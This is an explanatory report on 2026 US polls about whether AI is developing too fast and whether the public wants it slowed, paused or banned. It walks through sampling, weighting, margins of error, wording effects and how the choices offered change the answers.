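# Polls on whether AI should be slowed, and whether most forecasters expect it to harm human dignity

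## What can a survey about AI show, and what can it not?

Since 2023, polling organisations have regularly asked people whether artificial intelligence (AI) is developing too fast and what governments should do about it. Universities and research groups have put related questions to AI researchers, technology experts and forecasters. Campaigners and journalists tend to shorten the results. This report examines two of these short versions: that the public wants AI slowed, and that most forecasters expect AI to harm human dignity. Both are claims about what a group of people thinks, so surveys are the right evidence for them. But a survey records only the answers that particular people gave to questions worded in a particular way, and generalising from those answers to what "the public wants" can introduce many errors.

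### Four kinds of question

Pollsters ask four kinds of question about AI that journalists often confuse. In a pace question, they ask people to judge whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. In a policy question, they ask what should happen, for instance whether the government should regulate, slow, pause or ban AI development. They also ask about feelings, usually worry or excitement, and for predictions, such as whether AI will do society more harm than good.

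Recent American surveys contain examples of all four. In February 2026 Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan research organisation, asked 5,119 US adults about pace, and 63% said AI is advancing too quickly. Of the same people, 40% predicted that AI would have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, and 31% predicted a negative impact on themselves. In a separate survey in June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked about feelings, and 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The polling company Gallup asked a policy question as a trade-off. About 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, 9% wanted it to put fast development first, and 11% were unsure.

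In Pew's February survey, 63% of respondents said AI is advancing too quickly, and 31% said they expect it to be bad for them. Because the same people answered both questions, at least 32% of adults think AI is advancing too quickly but don't expect it to do them net harm.

Someone can consistently say that AI is moving "too fast" and still oppose a ban. Ruth, an invented respondent, keeps the books for a building firm. She answers "too fast" because her employer brought in an AI system before anyone had worked out who is responsible for its mistakes. She is more worried than excited, mostly because her son has just trained as a translator. But she would vote against a ban, because the system saves her most of every Friday and she expects to be better off for it in ten years. By "too fast", she means that AI is ahead of the rules at her workplace, so she would be as content to see the rules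 catch up as to see AI slow down. A pollster who recorded only her view of the pace could not tell that either would satisfy her.

Summaries of polls often go beyond what respondents were asked. In a memo of April 2026, the campaign group Public Citizen (2026) claims that American voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". Its first supporting figure is that 97% of Americans agree that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but people can want rules for a technology without opposing it. Balara (2025) is titled *Voters say go slow on AI development*, but in the Fox News poll it reports, voters chose between a careful approach to manage risks, which 8 in 10 favoured, and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, which 2 in 10 preferred. Careful development may well be slower, but the option voters chose was worded as "careful".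 In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority find AI's development faster than they expected, but they could be pleased about that.

### Who answers

In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from a list covering nearly the whole population, so that each person has a known chance of selection. Pew recruits a standing panel by posting letters to randomly chosen home addresses, then invites panel members to each survey. The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, uses a similar panel.

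People selected at random for a survey can decline to take part. In Pew's February survey, 87% of the invited panel members responded, but according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), the response rate falls to 3% after accounting for everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since left it. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) reports that, for a poll that July, 24.9% of the sampled households joined the panel and 29.7% of the invited members completed the survey, which multiply to an overall response rate of 7.4%. A low response rate does no harm unless the people who refuse think differently from those who answer. In that case the result is inaccurate, and a larger sample will not correct it.

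Pollsters try to correct this by weighting, or counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. Suppose half of a sample has a university degree, compared with 35% of the population. Each graduate then gets a weight of 0.7 (35 divided by 50) and everyone else a weight of 1.3 (65 divided by 50). If 70% of the graduates and 60% of the others think AI is moving too fast, the raw result is 65% and the weighted result is 63.5%. Caughey and colleagues (2020), in *Target Estimation and Adjustment Weighting for Survey Nonresponse and Sampling Bias*, recommend such adjustments even for probability samples, because non-response is widespread in opinion surveys.

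Weighting can only correct for the traits that the pollster weights on. AP-NORC uses age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and the 2024 presidential vote. It can't weight on attitudes to technology in the same way, because no census measures them. This matters more for AI than for most topics, since 1,112 of AP-NORC's 1,165 respondents in July answered over the web. If people who dislike computers are less likely to join a mostly online panel than others of the same age, education and politics, the sample will be more comfortable with technology than the public is, and weighting won't correct this. It is hard to say how large this error is for questions about AI, or whether it exists at all.

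People volunteer for an opt-in panel, usually for small rewards, and the pollster picks respondents from it and weights them to resemble the population. This is cheap and quick, but it also attracts people who click through surveys for the money. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, examined 11,114 respondents from one such online marketplace. He found that 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% answered yes to at least one of four trap questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no.

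Opt-in polls are still worth reading. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, Courtney Kennedy, then its head of survey methods, says they may come close to probability polls when measuring the opinion of all adults, such as their view of a president. But they have been inaccurate on young adults and on rare behaviours. She adds that some recent, badly weighted probability polls were also far off. By that standard, an opt-in poll's figure for what all adults think about AI is worth taking seriously, but its figure for adults under 30 deserves much less weight.

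In an expert canvassing, researchers invite a chosen list of experts to give their views. For *Being Human in 2035*, the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina invited more than 2,000 people, encouraged them to share the link, and received 301 responses. The researchers call the exercise "nonscientific". There is no complete list of technology experts from which to draw a random sample, and there are no known totals for weighting the responses, so the percentages describe only the people who answered (about 250 to 260 on each question). Experts with strong feelings about AI's effects on humanity may also have been more likely to respond. The centre later had the polling company SSRS ask the public about 12 human capacities, using a probability sample of 1,005. Those results can be generalized to American adults, whereas the canvassing results can't be generalized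 to experts.

### The margin of error

Even a flawless random sample will differ somewhat from the population by the luck of the draw. The margin of error is the range around a percentage that allows for this. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and everyone answers, it is

$$\text{margin of error} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share of respondents giving an answer and *n* is the number of respondents. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%: if the pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true share. The margin is widest when *p* is 0.5, and pollsters usually quote that widest value for the whole poll.

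In September 2026 AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults about AI. The formula gives

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{2140}} \approx 0.021$$

or about 2.1 percentage points. Yet Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a margin of 2.9 points for this poll. The gap comes from the design effect, the factor by which weighting and other departures from simple random sampling increase the variance of a result. The margin grows with the square root of the variance, so the implied design effect is (2.9 ÷ 2.12)², or about 1.9. In other words, AP-NORC's 2,140 interviews pin down the public's view about as well as 1,140 interviews from a simple random sample would. For the 64% who told AP-NORC that AI is developing too quickly, the range runs from roughly 61% to 67%.

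Weighting has this cost because it makes the result lean harder on some people than on others. A common approximation for the design effect is

$$\frac{n\sum w^2}{\left(\sum w\right)^2}$$

where *w* is each respondent's weight. In the example with the graduates it comes to 1.09, a small penalty. Pollsters who weight on six or seven traits at once end up with some respondents who count several times as much as others, and the penalty rises. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania states the figure outright for an AI survey of 1,320 adults in the summer of 2026: a design effect of 1.67 and a margin of 3.48 points. The simple formula gives 2.70 for that sample, and multiplying by the square root of 1.67 gives 3.49, which matches but for rounding. Many pollsters leave the design effect out and so understate their margins, according to the notes to Langer Research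 Associates' *MoE Machine*, an online calculator. A smaller published margin is therefore no proof of a better poll.

The margin of error is larger for subgroups than for the whole sample. In AP-NORC's July poll it was 3.7 points for all adults but 5.4 for Democrats, 6.0 for Republicans and 8.2 for independents. It is also larger when comparing two separate polls, where it equals the square root of the sum of their squared margins. If each poll has a margin of 3 points, their results must differ by more than about 4.2 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

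None of this applies to opt-in panels. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), guidance from AAPOR, the American association of survey researchers, restricts the margin to surveys in which each participant had a known chance of inclusion. Some opt-in pollsters report one anyway. *AI Toplines* (2026), from AIPI, an organisation that polls Americans on AI policy, gives a margin of 4.2% for 1,007 likely voters from web panels. That figure is best read as a measure of the sample's size and weighting, since it cannot account for differences between people who join web panels and people who don't. Even for probability samples, the margin covers only chance error. ABC News' *Sampling Error* lists other sources of error, including non-response and question wording and order.

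### How a question can push the answer

Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. If a pollster asks whether people agree that AI development should slow down, some of those who agree would also have agreed that it should speed up. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, less educated and less informed respondents are especially prone to this bias. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* shows that it can distort both the measured level of a belief and the belief's correlation with other things.

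A forced-choice question avoids the problem by making respondents pick between stated options, often without a neutral one. But it brings a different risk, because the pollster writes both options. In the Fox News question, each option included a reason, managing risks in one and staying ahead of China in the other, so a voter who wanted caution for some other reason had to endorse the stated one too.

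A "don't know" or "not sure" option lets people without an opinion say so, which lowers the percentage for every other answer. In Pew's question about the pace of AI, 16% chose this option and 63% said AI is advancing too quickly. Excluding those who were unsure raises the 63% to 75%. Both figures are correct, but they are not comparable, and a poll without the option will tend to produce a result closer to the higher one.

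Order effects arise when earlier questions, or the order of the answers, change what people choose. In December 2008, Pew found that 88% of Americans were dissatisfied with the state of the country when asked right after a question about President Bush's performance, compared with 78% otherwise. Pew's pace question in February 2026 came directly after the two predictions about AI's impact, so respondents already had possible harms and benefits in mind. Pew rotated the answers "too quickly" and "too slowly" so that neither would benefit from always being listed first, but rotating answers doesn't remove the effect of earlier questions.

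To measure effects like these, pollsters use split-ballot experiments, in which they randomly assign respondents different wordings of a question. Because the assignment is random, a statistically significant difference in the answers can be attributed to the wording.

### Majority, plurality and median

A majority is more than half of all respondents, while a plurality is the largest single group, whatever its size. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the 63% who think AI is advancing too quickly are a majority. The 40% who expect it to be bad for society are a plurality, ahead of the 31% who expect good and bad in equal measure and the 16% who expect mostly good. More Americans therefore predict harm than benefit, but those who predict harm are not a majority.

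Forecasters usually answer with a probability, and researchers usually report the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are ranked. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of some disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 30% and 60%. The median is 5% and the average is nearly 20%. Three of the five see a chance of at least 5%, which many people would find alarming. But only one thinks the disaster is more likely than not, so it would be false to say that most forecasters expect it.

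## How many people think AI is developing too fast?

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast. In five national polls between January and September 2026, 59% to 71% of respondents said AI was moving too fast, and no more than 8% said it was moving too slowly. In a sixth poll, of registered voters, about half said it was moving too fast.

AP-NORC's poll, conducted from 24 to 28 September, is the newest of the five. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story about the poll, reports that 64% of respondents chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

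Pew Research Center released its 63% figure on 17 June, four months after the interviews of 17 to 23 February. Pew rounds the figure up to "roughly two-thirds" in its heading for the result.

In polls by the magazine The Economist and the polling company YouGov, 71% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast in the poll of 9 to 11 May (The Economist/YouGov, 2026), and 65% thought so in the poll of 29 May to 1 June (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). YouGov (2026) describes the respondents to this series as adult citizens from its opt-in panel.

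Two polls covered registered voters only. In a January Fox News poll, 59% said the use of AI was spreading too quickly, 33% said at the right pace and 6% said too slowly (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September, Semafor reported that half of 1,502 registered voters thought AI was moving too fast (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026). A new organisation launched by Alex Bores commissioned that poll. Bores had lost a race for Congress in New York after the AI industry made him one of its main targets.

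| Poll | Dates (2026) | Sample | Question (exact wording in quotation marks) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, in RealClearPolling | January | Registered voters | Pace of the use of AI in the US | 59% | 33% | 6% | – |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing..." | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
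| The Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May | 1,549 adult citizens | "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" | 71% | 27% | 2% | Not offered |
| The Economist/YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 1,604 adult citizens | "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| Semafor's voter poll, in Gold | September | 1,502 registered voters | Whether AI is moving too fast | About 50% | – | – | – |
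| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Pace at which AI technology in the US is developing | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

Quinnipiac University's March result doesn't belong in the table because it compares the pace of AI with people's expectations. In that poll, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast and 8% said not as fast. Someone who had expected rapid progress and dreaded it would answer "about as fast".

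### Why the results range from 50% to 71%

The two Economist/YouGov polls show how much a "don't know" option can affect results. Both samples came from the same company's panel, three weeks apart. In early May, respondents had three options, and 71% chose "too fast". The later poll also offered "don't know", which 12% chose, while 65% chose "too quickly".

The six-point fall may reflect people without an opinion moving to "don't know", since the other two answers also fell, from 27% to 22% and from 2% to 1%. Chance is a less likely explanation. Each poll has a stated margin of 3.5 points, so two random samples of this kind would rarely differ by more than about 4.9 points, though this is only a rough guide because YouGov's respondents are volunteers. Opinion could in principle have shifted by six points in three weeks, but YouGov's article on the later poll describes the earlier question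 as "similar" and doesn't say that opinion changed.

With the "don't know" option, which 12% chose, "too fast" was six points lower, "the right pace" five points lower and "too slowly" one point lower. If the new option explains the whole difference, about half of the people without an opinion pick "too fast" when they have to pick an answer, compared with 74% (65 out of 88) of those with an opinion. Leaving out the unsure, which turns Pew's 63% into 75%, therefore probably overstates what Pew would have found without a "not sure" answer. If the 16% who were unsure in Pew's poll had split as YouGov's respondents seem to have done, about eight points would have gone to "too fast", for a total of 71%, the same as the Economist/YouGov figure from early May.

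The evidence is too weak to support such a close match, since the estimate of how unsure respondents split rests on small differences between two samples. The comparison also isn't a split-ballot experiment. The later question named both "too quickly" and "too slowly" and came right after one on whether AI reasons better than people do, while the early May question was the first about AI in its poll. Still, when both pollsters offered a way to say "I don't know", 63% and 65% said AI was developing too fast, a difference that chance could easily explain. On this topic, at least, YouGov's volunteers gave much the same answer as Pew's random sample.

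AP-NORC's 64% probably doesn't agree with the other two polls, although it appears to. Its three answers add up to 99%, so almost no one was counted as unsure, and the fairer comparison is with the 71% from early May. The two figures differ by seven points, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4.5.

Most of this gap is among Republicans. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI is developing too fast. In the early May poll, the figures were 77% and 68% (YouGov, 2026). Pollsters differ in how they treat independents who lean towards a party, and the margins of error for party groups are wide, perhaps five or six points in each poll. But those factors alone can't easily explain the 14-point difference among Republicans.

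The wording may be one reason. AP-NORC asked about AI in the United States, while YouGov and Pew asked about AI in general. Mentioning the country may remind people of its rivals, and Fortune reports that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to consider competition with countries like China highly important. The share answering "too slow" fits this explanation. It was 8% in the AP-NORC poll and 6% in the Fox News poll, which also asked about the United States, but only 1% or 2% in the three polls that named no country.

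The other possible reason is that Republicans changed their minds between May and September. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because of China, and some of his supporters may have come to agree with him. Both explanations could be true, but the Fox News poll dates from January, so a change over the summer can't explain its 6%. The wording is therefore the more likely cause of at least part of the difference. A split-ballot experiment on the words "in the U.S." could show how much they affect the answers.

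Democrats and Republicans differ on the pace of AI development but agree more closely on some other questions about AI. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow reports similar shares of Democrats and Republicans. The same was true of protecting American workers. A Republican who thinks the pace is about right may still want the government to keep AI under human control.

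The two lowest results both come from registered voters, so it is natural to ask whether voters are simply less worried about the pace than other adults. That could account for Fox News's 59% but not for Semafor's 50%. In the early May Economist/YouGov poll, 74% of respondents said they were registered to vote. Suppose that 64% of all adults think AI is moving too fast, as AP-NORC found. For the figure among registered voters to be 59%, about 78% of unregistered adults would have to think so, which is high but possible. For the figure among registered voters to be 50%, the share of unregistered adults would have to be

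$$\frac{64 - 0.74 \times 50}{0.26} \approx 104\%$$

which is impossible. Something else must lower the Semafor result. The pollster may have offered more answers, many voters may have been unsure, or the sample may have differed from the others in some way, and the share for a single answer can't distinguish between these. The client's interests are a poor explanation, since an organisation founded by a target of the AI industry would hardly want a low number. Of the 21 points between the highest and lowest results, the nine between Fox News and Semafor are the hardest to explain.

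The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they care about. Many of them may therefore not have a firm view of its pace, which would make their answers more sensitive to how a question is worded.

People can also think AI is advancing too quickly without expecting a catastrophe. In the poll of late May, 65% said that AI is advancing too quickly, while 22% agreed that everyone on earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Half disagreed. So at least 43% of respondents said "too quickly" without agreeing that superintelligence would kill everyone. In the same poll, 65% agreed that AI "will open up new ways of doing things" that people can't yet imagine, so at least 30% gave both that answer and "too quickly". Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with survey statements, may have inflated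 agreement with the statements about superintelligence and new ways of doing things. If so, the 43% is an underestimate, while the 30% may be too high.

### Has opinion changed since 2018?

The 2026 polls on the pace of AI development can't show a trend because the pollsters worded their questions differently. In order of fieldwork, the five fuller results for "too fast" rise and then fall (59%, 63%, 71%, 65% and 64%), but the 71% comes from the only poll known to have offered no "unsure" option.

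The oldest useful poll asked whether people supported AI development, not whether it was too fast. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reports that in 2018, before most people had heard of a chatbot that could write an essay, 41% of Americans supported developing AI, 22% opposed it and 37% did neither. Comparing that 22% with the 64% from September 2026 doesn't show that opposition has tripled, because the 2026 question was about pace.

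Pollsters can measure change only by repeating the same question to the same kind of sample. Pew Research Center has done this by asking whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows the results from Pew's June 2026 survey and its predecessors, along with the share of adults who told Pew they had heard or read "a lot" about AI.

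| Date | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Heard "a lot" about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | – |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 26% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 33% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 48% (February) |

The share of people who are more concerned than excited about AI rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2026. Fourteen of those points came in less than eight months, between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Since 2023 the share has moved by no more than two points, which could be due to chance in surveys with a margin of error of 1.8 points, like the one from June 2026.

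OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Pew began its December survey 12 days later, when only about a quarter of adults had heard a lot about AI. The December result is therefore a fairly good baseline. Opinion shifted in the months after the release.

Pew changed its wording, but too early to explain the 14-point rise in concern. In November 2021 it introduced the question with a short definition of "artificial intelligence computer programs", with recognising speech or pictures as examples. Such harmless examples may have kept concern down. Pew had dropped the definition by December 2022, yet concern was only one point higher. Either the definition made little difference, or its removal happened to offset a real decline in concern. Either way, the 14-point rise came afterwards, between two surveys with identical wording. Pew also ran both surveys entirely online, and began to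 include some telephone interviews only after June 2024, when concern had already levelled off.

A real change in opinion explains the higher concern in the 2023 survey much better than question order does. Earlier questions in that survey could have made people more worried, and order effects can be large, as Pew's ten-point difference in 2008 shows. But such an effect should fade when the surrounding questions change, and concern has been between 50% and 52% in each of the three surveys since.

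It is less clear that ChatGPT itself caused the change. In July 2023 Pew found that 18% of adults had ever used it and 27% had heard nothing at all about it. Two weeks later, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI. So at least a third of adults were more concerned than excited but had never used ChatGPT, and many of them must have formed their view from news and conversation. In March 2023, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, and an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Pew took no reading between December 2022 and late July 2023, so its polls can't separate the effects of these events or show whether concern rose all at once or gradually.

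Exposure to AI doesn't explain the trend in concern either. The share of adults who had heard a lot about AI grew by seven points while concern rose sharply, then by another 15 points while concern stayed flat. Use of ChatGPT more than doubled over the same three years, to 44%, but concern didn't change.

Pew's results have been flat since 2023, but the strength of people's concern may have changed, because the question has only three answers. Somebody who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is deeply worried in 2026 would give the same answer both times. Other questions suggest that some worries have grown. The share who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Over a similar period, the share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%, though confidence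 in companies to develop it responsibly barely changed.

Gallup's surveys with Bentley University show more movement. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% of Americans thought in 2023 that AI does more harm than good. That share fell to 31% in 2025 and rose to 39% in 2026, with the sharpest rise among young adults. In 2026, 52% thought that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 9% thought that it does more good. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years followed a similar path, from 75% to 73% and then 79%. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in the last year but is still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

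Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans polled by Quinnipiac in March 2026 thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025.

Gallup's and Quinnipiac's results are good evidence that judgements of AI became more negative between 2025 and 2026. Neither can show how opinion changed after ChatGPT's release, because Gallup's series starts in 2023 and Quinnipiac's comparison in 2025. Only Pew has results from before and after the jump. It isn't clear why Pew found that concern rose only two points in the year when Gallup found that perceived harm rose eight. Perhaps many people who were already uneasy about AI in 2025 thought then that its benefits matched its harms but no longer do. They would have moved from Gallup's middle answer to "more harm than good" without changing their answer to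 Pew.

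## Do people want AI slowed, paused or banned?

About two-thirds of Americans support a temporary pause on more powerful AI when pollsters ask only about that proposal. When pollsters also offer a milder option, such as slowing down or setting safety standards, far fewer choose a pause (30% in one poll and 21% in another). These results are compatible because people can support a pause but prefer another option.

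### Polls that offer several courses

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked adults which of four options came closest to their view of what American AI companies should do. Of those polled, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated," and 47% chose slowing down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer.

The 30% who chose the option to stop were supporting a pause, since companies could start again once someone had evaluated the safety of their systems. The share who want a permanent ban is probably smaller.

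In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. So at least 43% of adults have this concern but didn't choose to stop. Some of them may think the danger is real but unlikely, or that slower development would be enough to avoid it. Others may worry mainly about people misusing AI, which could still happen with existing systems if work on new ones stopped. When asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

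Quinnipiac also asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development. Adults supported this by 86% to 9%. Support was nine points higher than the 77% who chose stopping or slowing down, so at least 9% of adults would accept slower development to get safety standards but didn't choose it as a goal. Many poll questions about "slowing AI" measure only whether people would accept slower development for the sake of safety.

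The 77% may be somewhat high. Around the same time, 64% of adults told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, and it would be odd if many more people wanted companies to slow down than thought they were going too fast. In Quinnipiac's published results, the question about what companies should do comes after questions on human survival, harm from AI agents and trust in the leaders of AI companies. If the interviewers used the same order, respondents had just spent several minutes thinking about what could go wrong. The option to stop also gave evaluating safety as the reason, which appeals even to people who don't object to the pace.

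The poll's timing may also have affected the answers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Respondents who chose "slow down" in September 2026 were therefore agreeing with part of the industry.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published 12 days before Quinnipiac's results, similarly found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most of CBS's respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but Americans were also optimistic about scientific advances from AI. People with both views have a reason to prefer slowing AI to stopping it, since stopping would delay the advances as well as the dangers.

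The two organisations usually reach people in different ways. In a July survey, live interviewers for the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) called randomly generated phone numbers, while CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults about AI with YouGov in May. If both used these methods in September, a quirk of one sample is unlikely to explain why slowing AI was more popular than stopping it in both polls.

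### Polls about a single proposal

Most of the high figures for a pause come from questions that ask respondents whether they support a single proposal. In the summer of 2025 the polling company Verasight told 1,509 adults that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on building AI that could outperform people at most tasks. The pause would last until "stronger regulations are in place". According to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% favoured the idea (36% strongly), 16% opposed it (5% strongly) and 17% were not sure.

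Verasight sponsored the survey itself, so no client had an interest in the answer. But the question's wording favored the pause. It attributed the idea to experts without mentioning that other experts disagree or that a pause could have downsides, such as delaying new medicines. It also combined the pause with stronger regulations, so people who wanted the regulations but had no strong view of the pause had a good reason to say yes.

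Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, a result very close to Verasight's. The communications firm surveyed 2,000 adults in September and October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which has a clear interest in the result because it organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

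Nearly three-quarters of the same people supported slow, heavily regulated development. Regulating AI the way governments regulate software also ranked above the pause. At least a third of adults must have supported both a pause and slow development, which a company can't do at once, because the survey had them rate each approach separately. Among respondents who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and at least as many supported heavy regulation, so some supported both. Acquiescence bias may explain part of this overlap. "Support" in this survey means that people found an approach acceptable, not necessarily that they wanted it most.

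Bryson Gillette also gave its respondents more information about AI than most people have when they answer a poll. They read that many AI researchers think the step from AI as good as human experts to "superhuman" AI could take only months or weeks. They then rated reasons for and against developing superhuman AI. Sixty-seven percent called solving major scientific problems a good reason to develop it, and 66% called the possible extinction of humanity a good reason not to. If the survey followed the order of the published results, respondents did all this before answering the question about a pause. Their answers would then show what Americans think after a short briefing on both the benefits and the dangers.

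In the survey, about 30% of adults said superhuman AI should never be developed, and about 34% said companies should develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe. A majority therefore oppose building it under current conditions, but only about half of that majority oppose it permanently.

This distinction matters for a newer poll from the same firm. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Bryson Gillette published the poll under its own name in the autumn of 2026. It also found that 61% expect people to keep little or no control over such a system.

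The 58% could include people who mean "never" and people who mean "not until it's safe". If they split as adults did in the 2025 survey, about 27% of voters would oppose superintelligence permanently. This is a rough estimate because the two surveys covered different groups a year apart. Voters can also oppose what companies are doing without supporting a law against it. Some may want a government laboratory to do the work instead.

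Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) that 68% of voters support a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill combines a pause on AI development with a ban on superintelligence, so a single figure can't show how many voters want both parts and how many accept one to get the other. If the question named the bill's sponsors, many voters will have judged the bill by what they think of Sanders. The figure is almost the same as Verasight's, which is some reason to believe it, but it adds little evidence about what voters would choose if they had alternatives.

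The AI Literacy Lab (2023) at Northeastern University reported in October 2023 that 57% of Americans already thought AI development should stop for the time being.

### Why support falls beside a milder option

In June 2026 AIPI, the AI Policy Institute, tested how much the alternatives matter. It described three policies to 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels and had them choose between two at a time:

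- **No regulation.** AI companies would face no new requirements, and people who used AI to break the law would bear all the responsibility.
- **Guardrails.** Companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models. These would address extreme risks, including the use of AI to make bioweapons and AI evading human control.
- **A ban.** Building AI more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until research had proved that such systems would be safe.

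| Choice | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% guardrails, 8% no regulation | 14% |
| Guardrails or a ban | 66% guardrails, 21% ban | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation | 19% |

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) labels the third policy "an outright ban" in its charts, but the policy as worded is much closer to the pauses in the Verasight and Future of Life Institute surveys. The share of voters who chose it over no regulation, 63%, is also close to those surveys' results. When guardrails were also an option, 21% chose it. So at least 42% of voters prefer a temporary ban to no regulation but don't prefer it to guardrails.

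An invented electorate of 100 voters shows how this can happen without anyone changing their mind. Each voter ranks a pause, safety rules and doing nothing:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Pause | Rules | Nothing |
| 45 | Rules | Pause | Nothing |
| 25 | Rules | Nothing | Pause |
| 10 | Nothing | Rules | Pause |

Suppose a pollster asks these voters only whether they support a pause, and they compare it with doing nothing. The voters in the first two rows say yes, so the poll finds 65% support. If a second pollster asks them to choose between a pause and rules, only the 20 voters in the first row choose the pause, and the other 80 choose rules. If a third pollster offers all three policies, the pause gets 20%, rules get 70% and doing nothing gets 10%. A campaigner who says 65% of voters support a pause and an opponent who says 80% prefer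 something else would both be telling the truth.

How people answer a yes-or-no question about pausing AI depends on what they think will happen without a pause. In Pew's polling, about two-thirds of adults had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Many of them probably assume that companies would otherwise carry on much as they like.

Ruth, the bookkeeper who thinks AI is moving too fast but would vote against banning it, could answer the same way. If Verasight asked her about a pause until stronger regulations are in place, she might well say yes, because she wants the regulations and a pause on future systems wouldn't take away the one that saves her most of every Friday. If AIPI offered her a choice between guardrails and a temporary ban on more powerful systems, she would choose the guardrails. In both cases she wants somebody to be responsible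 when the system makes a mistake.

The same reasoning can reconcile Quinnipiac's results with Verasight's. Suppose that everyone who chose stopping in the Quinnipiac poll would also support a pause if it were the only proposal. To reach Verasight's 67%, another 37% of adults would have to support it, or 79% of those who chose slowing down. A share this large is plausible because these people already want slower development and Verasight's question offered no other way to express that.

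A milder option attracts people only if it addresses their worries. AIPI also asked people about banning data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, from their local area. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative included guardrails on the centre's AI systems and help for displaced workers, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the regulated data centre. This 19-point drop in support compares with a 42-point drop for the ban on more powerful AI. One likely reason is that some people oppose data centres because of noise or electricity bills, which safety rules for AI models don't address.

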